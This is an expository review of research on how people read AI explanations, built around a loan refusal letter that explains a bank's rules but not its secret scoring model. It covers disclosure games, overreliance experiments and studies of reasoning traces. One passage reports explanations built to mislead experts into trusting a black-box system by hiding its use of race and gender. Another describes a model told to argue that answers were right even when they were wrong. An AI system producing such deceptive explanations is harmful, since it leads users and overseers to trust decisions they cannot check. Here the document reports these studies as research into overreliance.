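By contrast, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that a rational listener treats silence as bad news, because anyone with good news would have shared it. If listeners think like this, informed parties end up disclosing everything.

Suppose five banks have scoring models whose quality ranges from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Each bank knows the quality of its own model and can publish an audit that proves it, at no cost. Applicants prefer better models. They know the five models cover the whole range, but not which bank has which.

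If every bank stays silent, applicants can only assume that each model is of average quality, which is 3. The banks with models rated 4 and 5 are above that average, so they publish their audits. Applicants now know that the silent banks' models are rated 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so the bank with the model rated 3 also gains by publishing. The remaining two average 1.5, so the bank with the model rated 2 publishes as well. Only the bank with the worst model is still silent, and applicants correctly conclude that its model is rated 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

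An applicant who reasoned this way would read the refusal letter very differently from how the students read their shortened diagrams. Because the bank explained its rules but not its model, the applicant would infer that the model is probably poor.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that disclosure does a bank no harm. Suppose that publishing an audit hurts a bank as much as losing 0.6 quality points would, perhaps because competitors could learn from the audit. The bank rated 2 would end up with 1.4 if it published, but applicants would credit it with 1.5 if it and the worst bank both stayed silent. It therefore stays silent, and applicants can't tell the two banks apart. A real bank might also stay silent to protect an excellent model, or because it doesn't know how good its model is, so its silence would be only weak evidence that the model is bad.

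Unravelling also requires applicants to work through the reasoning. If they assume that any silent bank is average, banks rated 1 and 2 can stay silent and be taken for banks rated 3.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so silence indicated unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Their actions were strongly related to their stated beliefs, which suggests that they misjudged what silence meant rather than just playing carelessly.

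Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and the amount they withheld was strongly related to those predictions. If banks understand their customers as well as these senders understood receivers, banks with poor models have little reason to publish.

The disclosure game separates failing to notice an omission from misinterpreting it. Students who saw a shortened fault tree had nothing to remind them of the ignition system, so they may never have thought of it. Receivers in a disclosure game can see that the sender could have disclosed something but did not. Many of them still drew too mild a conclusion, so making an omission visible may not be enough for people to interpret it correctly.

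### From car trouble to a secret model

The students could have filled the gaps in the fault tree from memory, because most people have heard of a flat battery. An applicant can't recall what is in a secret model and can only reason that it contains something unknown. The fault-tree experiments did not test whether people can do that. Applicants might overlook missing information more than the students did, because they have nothing specific to recall. They might equally overlook it less, because the letter at least mentions a score.

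An omitted branch of the fault tree also differs in kind from an undisclosed model. Each branch is a way for a car to fail, so anyone who overlooks one overlooks a danger. A scoring model is a step in the process and may be very good, so people who think little about it are not necessarily too confident in it.

An experiment closer to the loan case could use a fault tree for wrongful refusals. The branches might include a mistake in the applicant's recorded income, an error in the debt calculation and a misjudgement by the scoring model. Half the participants would see the full diagram, and the other half would see it without the scoring model branch. Everyone would estimate how many refusals in 100 are wrong. If the group with the shortened diagram gave a lower number, the car result would also hold for a hidden model.

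Even that number would not measure trust, because someone might think that refusals are rarely wrong and still not want a secret model to decide about their own mortgage. Gehlbach and colleagues came closer by asking about confidence, but they asked people how confident they were in their own recommendation rather than in a system that had made one for them.

Another difference is feedback, which varies among the people who use AI. An applicant may take out only a few loans in a lifetime and never learn whether a refusal was a mistake. A loan officer who sees hundreds of the model's scores, and later finds out who repaid, is more like the receivers who got repeated feedback. The officer may learn what to infer from the bank's silence about its model, but only from approved loans, since nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

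## What people read into explanations of AI systems

Most people know something about cars before they see a fault tree, but an AI system is usually new to them. Researchers can therefore test what people learn from an explanation of the system and what they add to it themselves.

### A fuller explanation of a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues tested whether soundness or completeness improves understanding more. They recruited 17 people aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science, and built a music recommender with two stages. Each participant named five artists. In the first stage, the program searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 with the most similar tastes, and picked 20 artists those users often played. In the second stage, 100 decision trees voted on songs by those artists, using features such as tempo and loudness.

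Participants listened to up to eight recommended songs with paper explanations in front of them. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the program had chosen it. There were four versions of the explanations:

| Version | Explanation of the song stage | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes |
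| Medium on both | One simpler tree that imitated them | 10 | No |
| Sound but incomplete | Sample of the real trees | 5 | No |
| Complete but unsound | A rule with a single feature | 15 | Yes |

The bank's refusal letter is most like the sound but incomplete version.

The researchers scored each participant's understanding by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones, then converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. They counted statements from both the session and a questionnaire at the end. For example, saying that the program found artists through similar listeners raised the score, while saying that it considered the singer's tone of voice lowered it.

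Completeness mattered more than soundness. Three of the four highest scores came from people with the sound and complete version, and the top score was 8.4. The researchers had expected the medium version to strike the best balance, but most of its readers scored near the bottom. People with either of the two most complete versions named more of the song features that the program used (5.5 on average, against 4.3 for the others) and fewer that it did not use (4.6 against 6.3).

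A study this small can't establish much. Each group had four or five members, so one unusually attentive person could change a group's result, and the researchers called the study qualitative. The more complete versions also differed from the others in several ways, so the study can't show which addition helped. Participants who had the overview could also earn points by repeating it. The result is a reason to suspect that people understand a system poorly when nobody tells them how its stages fit together, but it doesn't reliably show how large the effect is.

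As the explanation of the song stage became more accurate, fewer people understood how the program chose artists. The researchers suspect that the detailed song sheets drew attention away from the artist stage. But the groups also differed in how fully the artist stage was explained to them. Everyone with the least accurate song explanation had the fullest explanation of the artist stage, while half of those with the most accurate song explanation had the least complete one.

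All 17 participants assumed at some point that the program used information it did not have, even though every version of the explanation included a complete list of the program's inputs. They also had trouble telling an inaccurate explanation from an incomplete one. The researchers asked separately whether the explanations were accurate and whether they included everything important, and participants gave nearly the same answer to both questions. The three lowest combined ratings came from the group whose explanations were complete but inaccurate. One member of that group couldn't understand why the sheets kept mentioning only loudness.

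People with the sound but incomplete version trusted their explanations more than that, although their understanding of the recommender was among the worst. Critics of the refusal letter would fear this combination. But the participants rated the explanations, so we can't tell from their ratings how good they thought the undescribed parts of the program were.

### Stated and unstated information

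Kulesza and colleagues recorded whatever mistakes people happened to make. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested for one particular mistake, which is drawing a conclusion that an explanation does not support. (Three of them later wrote *Explanation Navigator*.)

One study recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom, about four-fifths of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants read about a home health system that uses seven measurements, such as glucose, blood pressure and body mass index, to predict whether someone has a high risk of a chronic disease. The system was a decision tree for about half of the participants and a logistic regression for the rest. A logistic regression multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results to estimate the risk.

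Every participant saw four types of explanation. Each was for a different disease and patient, so that participants could not apply what they had learned from one to the next. For each type, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer from the explanation. One statement was about information in the explanation, so a careful reader could tell whether it was true. The other was about information the explanation left out, so the correct answer was always "cannot infer".

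The feature-importance chart described the whole model, not a single prediction. One statement about information the explanation gave was that the model used all seven measurements and that glucose was the most important. One about information it left out was that a higher BMI and insulin level would increase the predicted risk. But a long bar for BMI shows only that BMI matters to the model, not whether a higher BMI raises or lowers the predicted risk.

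| Type of explanation | What it shows | Correct on stated information |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | A map of how one patient's prediction changes as two measurements vary | 85% |
| Feature importance | A ranking of the measurements for the model overall | 68% |
| Counterfactual | The smallest change that would have reversed one patient's prediction | 53% |
| Model architecture | The whole tree or equation | 50% |

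People did much worse on unstated information. They did best with counterfactuals, where 39% correctly answered that they could not infer the statement, and significantly worse with the other three types. Guessing at random among the three answers would be right 33% of the time. "Cannot infer" was the correct answer to four of the eight questions, but people chose it fewer than two times on average.

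Some of the wrong answers may have come from prior knowledge rather than from misreading the chart. Many people know that a high BMI is linked to diabetes, and could have agreed for that reason that it would raise the predicted risk. Their belief about the model might even have been true. Similarly, an applicant might rely on common sense to assume that missed payments lower a credit score, even though the letter doesn't support that belief.

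Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading. People understood decision surfaces and feature-importance charts best, rated them the easiest, and often read too much into them. But the evidence for a general rule is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The model architecture was hard to understand, yet people were not significantly better at recognising its limits than the limits of the two easy types. People who understood more of the stated information also did not do significantly worse on the unstated information.

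Most of the contrast therefore comes from counterfactuals, which participants also considered the least detailed. Perhaps an explanation that seems to lack detail makes readers more careful about what they infer from it, though the study did not test this.

The model architecture explanation showed people the entire model, yet only half of them correctly answered the question about stated information, which complicates the case for completeness. Participants spent about 13 minutes on the whole survey, whereas Kulesza and colleagues gave people sessions of up to two hours with a single system. A complete explanation may help only people who have the time to work through it.

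The researchers also asked people how confident they were in each answer. For all four types, people who were right about stated information were more confident than those who were wrong. But on unstated information, for feature importance and model architecture, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't draw one. There was no significant difference for the other two types.

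Part of this reversal could come from the format, since people may choose "cannot infer" simply because they are unsure. But the least confident quarter of participants chose it only slightly more often than average (1.95 times versus 1.88).

For the loan case, the study's most important limit is that its models had no hidden part. The researchers deliberately chose transparent models so that the explanations would be perfectly accurate and any mistake would be the reader's. The participants read too much into the explanations, as a loan applicant would by concluding from a refusal letter that paying off a credit card would raise their score. The same applicant might also conclude that the bank's scoring model, which they can't see, is accurate. The experiment did not measure that kind of confidence in a hidden stage.

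Some readers notice when an explanation leaves out how the AI works. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) used a loan scenario, in which one participant found the explanation useful but had trouble trusting it without knowing how the AI worked. Participants also understood counterfactuals less well than feature-based explanations.

### From single predictions to the whole model

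In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied whether people who see explanations of single predictions come to believe they understand the whole model. They used a model too complex for anyone to understand in full.

Participants played private lenders on an imaginary crowdlending platform. Their screen showed 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. A model that combined 100 decision trees made the predictions from seven facts about each request. Coloured cells showed how much each fact had raised or lowered the predicted risk. These amounts were based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total fairly among contributors. Here the total was the difference between a borrower's predicted risk and the average of 32%. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the prediction by 7 percentage points. Participants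 could also load other requests, or invent a borrower and see the prediction.

Each explanation covers one borrower. Three dependants might count differently for a self-employed borrower, and a reader can discover that only by comparing many cases.

Forty people took part with a moderator on a video call, and 107 crowd workers took part alone. They rated their own understanding several times on a scale from 1 to 7. A 1 meant they could name the model's inputs, a 4 meant they knew the relative importance of those inputs, and a 7 meant they knew the effect of each value and how the inputs interacted.

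| Average rating after... | With a moderator | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | (not asked) | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting the model's answers to eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing how many they got right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised the crowd workers' ratings. Writing an account of the model then lowered the ratings given by people with a moderator, as expected from the illusion of explanatory depth, but did not significantly change those given by people working alone. The crowd workers had also spent less time exploring the explanations, an average of 3.8 minutes compared with 9.8. Most of them revised their opinion only when they saw their test results.

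People predicted the model's answers poorly. Those with a moderator got an average of 2.85 out of eight right, and those working alone got 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. They had learned something about the model, but less than they thought. By the end, 63% of those with a moderator and 72% of those working alone rated their understanding lower than they had just after exploring the explanations.

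Six participants thought aloud during the task, and their comments suggest how the mistaken impressions formed. They noticed striking cases and remembered them as rules. One rule was that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, which overlooked the effect of other facts such as gender. Some also assumed that each fact always pushes the prediction in the same direction, and called the model illogical when they found an exception.

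The experiment is good evidence that people overestimated their understanding, but weaker evidence that the explanations caused them to. The crowd workers already rated their understanding at 4.33 after seeing only predictions, so much of the overestimate may have existed before they saw any explanation. The later rise of 0.42 could partly reflect the extra time they spent with the data. Chromik and colleagues also had no comparison group that took the test without seeing explanations. Almost anyone who learns that they got fewer than three of eight answers right will rate their own understanding lower, whether or not they saw explanations.

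Researchers still often measure how well people feel they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people viewed charts explaining an AI system's decisions, with and without text written by a language model. On average, the text increased people's sense of understanding by 0.47 times the standard deviation of their individual changes, and their trust in the AI by 0.39 times the equivalent figure. A statistical analysis suggested that trust rose partly because people felt they understood more. If that feeling is as unreliable as it was among the lenders, some of the added trust may be unwarranted.

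Trust can also depend on which factors an explanation names. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed 41 experts different explanations of the same black-box system. Of those who saw only an explanation that included race and gender, 10% trusted the system. Two other explanations, built to mislead, led people to trust it, and the deciding factor seemed to be whether race and gender appeared. The woman's loan letter lists true reasons for the refusal but not her sex, and it might still have a similar effect, because readers may assume that a model ignores whatever its explanation doesn't mention.

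### Showing one stage and rating another

These studies measured people's understanding of a model or their trust in it, but none explained one stage of a process and then asked people about another. Experiments that do this seem scarce. One on self-driving cars is similar, but it showed people each stage's output instead of explaining the reasons for it.

A self-driving car detects the objects around it, predicts what they will do, and then plans its own path. For *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) recorded a drive through the busy centre of Ulm, Germany, and asked 216 people in the United States to watch the video and imagine sitting in an automated car.

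The researchers made eight versions of the video, one for each combination of showing or hiding the three stages. When detection was visible, colours marked the pedestrians, vehicles and signs that the car had recognised. When prediction was visible, circles above pedestrians showed whether the car predicted they would cross, and arrows showed the predicted paths of other vehicles. When planning was visible, arrows marked the car's planned path. Each person watched one version and then rated the car's abilities from 1 to 7, including those that belonged to stages they had not seen.

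If a view of one stage simply made people more confident in the others, these ratings should have gone up. Several of them went down:

| Rating | Predictions hidden | Predictions visible |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises all pedestrians | 5.65 | 4.51 |
| Recognises all vehicles | 5.73 | 5.02 |
| Steers well | 5.99 | 5.64 |

The car drove identically in every version. Displaying the planned path lowered people's ratings of how well the car recognised signs and predicted what others would do, and their overall trust in the system fell from 3.54 to 3.11 out of 5. The researchers reported no overall effect of the detection display on prediction ratings, but with only about 27 people per version, they could easily have missed a small one.

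The displays probably lowered the ratings because they exposed mistakes. The detections and pedestrian predictions came from real neural networks, so they flickered and were sometimes wrong. Colley and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which people judge one quality of a thing by their impression of another. Viewers who saw the car get a pedestrian's intentions wrong may have decided that it was also worse at detecting objects and steering.

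Viewers may also have based their ratings on evidence in the display. A pedestrian with no circle overhead could look like one the car had failed to notice, so the prediction display contained some information about detection. That would not explain the lower rating for steering, but that difference was small, and the researchers ran so many comparisons that a few would probably reach significance by chance.

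The averages also combine people who could see the stage they were rating with people who could not. Half of those who rated detection could see the detection display, so the effect on people's opinions of a stage they can't see could be larger or smaller than these figures.

The experiment also did not vary how well the hidden stages worked, as a full test of misplaced confidence would. The ratings still give some indication of misplaced confidence. People rated their agreement that the car recognises all pedestrians perfectly in every situation, which nobody could know from a short video, and those who saw no predictions still averaged 5.65 out of 7. The researchers interpret this as excessive trust and think the displays helped to correct it.

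Other studies of car displays had different results. An earlier simulated-drive experiment, *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021), displayed only the detected objects. Trust was higher with the most informative display than with none, but the difference just missed statistical significance. According to the 2022 paper, people in the earlier research also rated the car better at recognising things. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) describes another study in which displaying the planned path increased trust, the opposite of the Ulm video result.

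People's opinion of the whole car may therefore depend on how well the visible stage appears to work. The bank's visible stages are two simple comparisons, which are hard to get wrong and easy for an applicant to check. If impressions spread from one stage to another, the refusal letter would make the secret scoring model look better. The car experiment did not test this, because no participant saw a stage that worked perfectly.

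## Whether explanations make people accept wrong answers

Much of the research on AI explanations measures behaviour instead of trust or understanding. Participants see an AI system's answer, with or without an explanation, and accept or reject it. If an explanation leads them to accept more wrong answers, it has probably made them too confident in something, though not necessarily in the part of the process it leaves unexplained.

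### Counting right and wrong answers separately

Underreliance, the opposite of overreliance, means rejecting a right answer. To measure either, researchers have to use questions whose answers they already know, and count separately how often people accept the AI's right answers and its wrong ones.

Suppose three equally skilled loan officers review the same 100 old loans, each with a model's recommendation to approve or refuse it. The bank knows who repaid, so it can tell that 80 recommendations are right and 20 are wrong. One officer sees no explanations, and the other two each see a different kind.

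| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 of 80 (75%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 70 | 70 |
| Explanation A | 68 of 80 (85%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 80 | 76 |
| Explanation B | 76 of 80 (95%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 80 | 92 |

Both explanations raise total acceptance from 70 to 80, but only B helps an officer tell good recommendations from bad ones. An officer with explanation A accepts more of both.

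Explanation A still increases the number of correct decisions, from 70 to 76, because most of the recommendations are right. If the model were right only half the time and the officers accepted right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as before, the officer with explanation A and the officer with no explanation would each get 62.5 decisions in 100 right, on average. Neither higher agreement nor higher accuracy is therefore enough to show that people's judgement has improved.

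Researchers also need to know how well people decide without the AI, because a loan officer who would have approved a bad loan anyway has not been misled by a recommendation to approve it.

### Early studies of acceptance and trust

Many early studies could not show whether explanations improved people's judgement or only made them accept more of the AI's answers. The AI systems were much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people follow the AI more often improved the results. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) instead used tasks on which people and the AI performed about equally well. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports that explanations in such studies appeared to increase acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, even when people had written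 the explanations.

Technical training does not reliably prevent this kind of error. Kaur and colleagues (2020) found in *Interpreting Interpretability* that data scientists often misread the output of tools meant to explain models and trusted it too much.

Other studies found that explanations did not increase trust. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, had people label 15 tweets as offensive or not, then label the same tweets again while seeing a classifier's labels. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. One group saw each tweet with the four words that mattered most to the classifier highlighted, a second saw four random words highlighted, and a third saw no highlights. The study had 286 usable participants across the nine combinations of accuracy and highlighting.

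Highlights never raised people's reported trust. For the most accurate classifier, the average rating was 3.0 without highlights and 2.7 with either kind of highlight. But people's behaviour followed a different pattern. The table shows how often they switched from a right label to the classifier's wrong one, as a percentage of their opportunities to do so.

| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
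|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 36% | 17% | 6% |
| 76% | 12% | 13% | 11% |
| 3% | 7% | 7% | 9% |

Faithful highlights made people more likely to follow the most accurate classifier's mistakes, even though those people said they trusted it slightly less. This result is fragile because the classifier made so few mistakes that each person had only about one chance to follow one. Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural measure ambiguous and recommend further validation. The other two classifiers made more mistakes, and highlights made almost no difference to how often people followed them.

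People also judged how each classifier worked by whether its labels were right. They rated the classifier that was right 3% of the time as much less predictable than the one that was right 97% of the time, though the two were equally predictable because they always gave opposite labels.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues disagreed with the view that people overrely on AI because of fixed habits of mind. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In a simplified version of their account, people check an answer when the effort is worth less to them than this expected gain:

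gain from checking = chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the check reveals the error × value of being right

Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time and a check always reveals the error. The check is worth 10 cents on average if a right answer earns 50 cents, but only a fifth of a cent if a right answer earns one cent, and few people would spend a minute checking for that. An explanation can make checking more worthwhile by making it easier or more likely to reveal a mistake.

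Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone, so participants had little reason to defer to it. With four exits, people who guessed at random would agree with a wrong suggestion 25% of the time, compared with 50% on a yes-or-no question.

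Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze, or written out as directions such as "left, up, right". Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

In the largest mazes, 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the highlighted path accepted fewer wrong exits than people who saw only the suggestion. In the 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference. The account predicts this for the smallest mazes, because people can solve those almost as easily as they can check a path. The researchers had expected a benefit in the 25 by 25 mazes.

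The written directions did no better than the suggestion alone, although they contained the same information as the highlights. To use the directions, people had to trace each step on the maze themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this effort helps explain the earlier results. In a reading test, for example, studying the AI's explanation can take about as much effort as answering the question.

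People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a right answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In another study, participants could solve a maze for 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion, or for fewer credits with an explanation too. They gave up about 19 more credits for highlights than for written directions, which suggests they cared about the effort an explanation saved.

A small exploratory study tested explanations that made errors more obvious. Fifteen people saw the path turn blue after it crossed a wall, and they accepted no wrong exits. Another 16 saw the path stop at the wall. They also accepted fewer wrong exits than people who saw only a suggestion, so an explanation with a visible gap can reduce overreliance.

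In that study, though, the path stopped only when the AI was wrong, so any gap meant an error. The bank's refusal letter always leaves out the scoring, whether the score is right or wrong, so the gap doesn't help an applicant judge the decision.

The maze explanations left out how the AI searched the maze, but participants could still use them to verify its answer. If a path leads from the start to an exit without crossing a wall, that exit is right, however the AI found it. Few decisions allow this kind of check. For example, a bank that rejects a loan application can't prove in a letter that the applicant would have failed to repay.

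### When the error is in the hidden part

Vasconcelos and colleagues listed incomplete explanations among the cases that researchers still had to test, but their account implies that explaining the bank's rules cannot reduce overreliance on wrong scores, however clear the explanation is or however much is at stake. If the fault lies in the secret scoring model, comparing 52 with 60 cannot reveal it, so people gain nothing by checking.

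The explanation would increase overreliance only if it also affected people's estimate of how likely the answer is to be wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust from influencing their results, for example by never telling participants how accurate the AI was and by giving no feedback during the main task. Their experiments are therefore better evidence about the effort of checking than about confidence.

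Some increase in confidence would be reasonable. Suppose 20 of 100 loan recommendations are wrong, five because the bank misapplied its published rules and 15 because of errors in the secret score. If an officer checks a recommendation against the rules and finds no mistake, it must be one of the 95 that apply the rules correctly. Of those, 15 are wrong, so the chance of an error has fallen from 20% to about 16%.

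An officer who now thinks the chance of an error is 5% has become too confident, and has treated a check of the rules as if it also covered most of the score. Researchers who know how often each part fails can use this calculation to decide how much extra confidence a partial explanation justifies.

Doctors seem to have recognised a similar problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians had no time to study explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation. Validation measures how often the whole system is right, so it covers the unexplained part as well as the explained one.

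### Written reasons and highlighted phrases

Highlighting and written text also had different effects in a more realistic task. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 other people judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Their training taught that good praise is specific and acknowledges effort, so "good job" is not enough.

The AI, a version of GPT-4, labelled each piece of praise as effective or not. Participants worked under five conditions, with 20 items in each: no AI help, the label alone, the label with a written reason, the label with highlighted phrases, and the label with both. The researchers chose the items so that the AI was wrong about four in every 20. The figures below are averages for the two groups of participants combined.

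| | Wrong when the AI was wrong | Wrong when the AI was right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 53% | 24% | 71% |
| Label only | 71% | 17% | 72% |
| Label and highlights | 72% | 15% | 73% |
| Label and written reason | 77% | 14% | 74% |
| Label, highlights and reason | 78% | 12% | 75% |

Written reasons increased overreliance and reduced underreliance, and both effects were statistically significant. Highlighting had no significant effect on either. Like explanation A in the loan example, the written reasons led people to accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. People did slightly better on the 16 items where the AI was right and slightly worse on the four where it was wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

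People working without AI (top row) got more than half of these items wrong, probably because the AI tended to fail on praise that people also find hard to judge. The AI added about 25 percentage points to that error rate, bringing it to the 78% in the last row. Without the comparison group, readers could mistakenly attribute all of the 78% to the AI.

The label alone accounts for about 18 of those 25 points, so showing people the AI's answer did more to make them accept its mistakes than adding an explanation did.

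The cost-benefit account does not explain these results especially well. People took about 6 seconds per item with the label alone and about 11 with a written reason, so they apparently read the reasons before accepting more wrong labels. The reasons may have been easy to read but hard to check. A sentence claiming that the praise acknowledges the student's effort can sound plausible even when it is false, whereas a path through a wall is plainly wrong.

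The results also show that highlighting is not safer in itself. How much it helps seems to depend on whether it exposes errors. In the maze task, the highlights showed every step of the AI's solution. In the tutoring task, they marked phrases the AI counted as good praise, and readers still had to decide whether they agreed. In the tweet experiment, the highlights may even have drawn people towards the most accurate classifier's mistakes.

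The trained tutors accepted fewer wrong labels than the other participants, but they also rejected more correct ones. Because the AI was usually right, the tutors were slightly less accurate overall. Their extra scepticism would have been more useful if the AI had been wrong more often.

### Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations

Language models can produce far longer explanations than a highlighted phrase or a one-sentence reason. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested several kinds on mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they knew enough to follow an explanation, but most could not solve the problems themselves.

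The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. Everyone saw eight problems and an answer to each from the model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned an extra 25 cents for each one they correctly judged as right or wrong. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a short summary of the trace written by another model.

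The fourth group saw an argument that the answer was right. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote this argument afterwards, following instructions to explain why the answer was correct even when it was wrong. The fifth group saw a two-sided explanation, in which V3 argued for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (percentage points) |
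|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and almost the same number of wrong ones. The paper concludes that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but its figures for traces do not support this. A second set of results in the paper implies slightly different rates, with acceptance of wrong answers rising from 53.3% to 55.2%, but a two-point rise would also be weak evidence of harm.

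The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Traces reduced it from 47.3% to 41.9% because people accepted more right answers, while the number of wrong answers they accepted stayed about the same. Measuring whether an explanation helps people reject mistakes therefore requires looking at the wrong answers separately.

Summaries also did slightly better than the paper suggests, since people who saw them accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation.

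The differences for wrong answers are too small to rely on. Each condition produced only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a gap of up to about 14 points between two conditions could easily arise by chance. The largest gap is 11 points, between the one-sided and two-sided explanations. The figures are consistent with a one-sided argument increasing overreliance and a two-sided one reducing it, but a larger study could reverse either result.

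There are good reasons to expect two-sided explanations to help. Palod and colleagues compare them to academic peer review, in which an editor weighs the strengths and weaknesses that reviewers describe. The argument against an answer may also remind readers of errors they would not have thought of, much as a full fault tree reminded students of causes that the shortened trees left out.

The objections in the two-sided explanations do not always point to real mistakes. For one correct answer to a calculus problem, V3 warned that someone might have forgotten to halve a result or made a mistake in a later step, without identifying an actual mistake. The two-sided explanations could also be twice as long as the one-sided ones, so the extra reading may account for some of the difference.

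After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. V3, which wrote the arguments, had played no part in producing R1's answers, so its arguments could show why an answer might be right but not how R1 had reached it. The result shows that an explanation can seem to describe how an AI reached its answer even when it contains no information about that. It does not prove that participants misunderstood where the answers came from, because some may have said yes because the argument helped them understand the problem.

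When people rated a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted 36% but judged 67% correctly. People may have taken a confusing trace as a warning that something had gone wrong. Companies that replace traces with tidy summaries could be removing that warning, although people in the study who saw summaries did not accept more wrong answers than those who saw the full traces.

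### Missing and misread steps

Unlike Palod and colleagues' study, *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) controlled which errors the reasoning contained. The researchers showed 800 people a picture and a short description of a social situation, followed by an AI's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Each person saw one case, with either sound reasoning or a version in which the researchers had removed an important step or added a contradiction or an invented detail.

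| Reasoning shown | Said it contained an error | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Step removed | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail added | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People were much worse at noticing a missing step than a false or inconsistent one. The 39.4% figure overstates how well they did, because 15.5% of people reported an error when there was none. The question also prompted them to look for a factual or logical error, and readers without that prompt may notice fewer.

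The omissions were small, and readers could in principle fill them in from the picture and the description, unlike a loan applicant, who cannot reconstruct a missing scoring step. However, some of the steps the researchers removed may have seemed too obvious to state, in which case a reader who saw no error was being reasonable.

Across all the flawed versions, people who missed the error rated their trust in the system at 3.12 on average, close to the 3.23 from people who read sound reasoning. Those who noticed the error averaged 1.99. This fits the idea that an unnoticed gap does not lower trust, but the researchers could not assign people to notice or miss an error. People who already distrusted the AI may have read more critically and so noticed the error.

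The verdict also influenced how people judged the reasoning. When the reasoning was sound, 4% of people reported an error if the verdict matched the accepted answer, compared with 27% if it was wrong. That may be sensible, because good reasoning seldom leads to a bad conclusion. But it means that people are least likely to look for gaps when they like the answer, such as when a bank approves their loan.

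A reader can also notice every sentence in a trace and still misunderstand how the model used it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people could tell which steps in a trace influenced later ones. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for simple school maths problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model generate a later sentence again, with random sampling turned off. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

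Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question showed a marked sentence from a trace and four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced it. Participants also saw how the marked sentence would have changed. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and spending longer on a question did not help. The most popular choice was right for only 40% of the questions.

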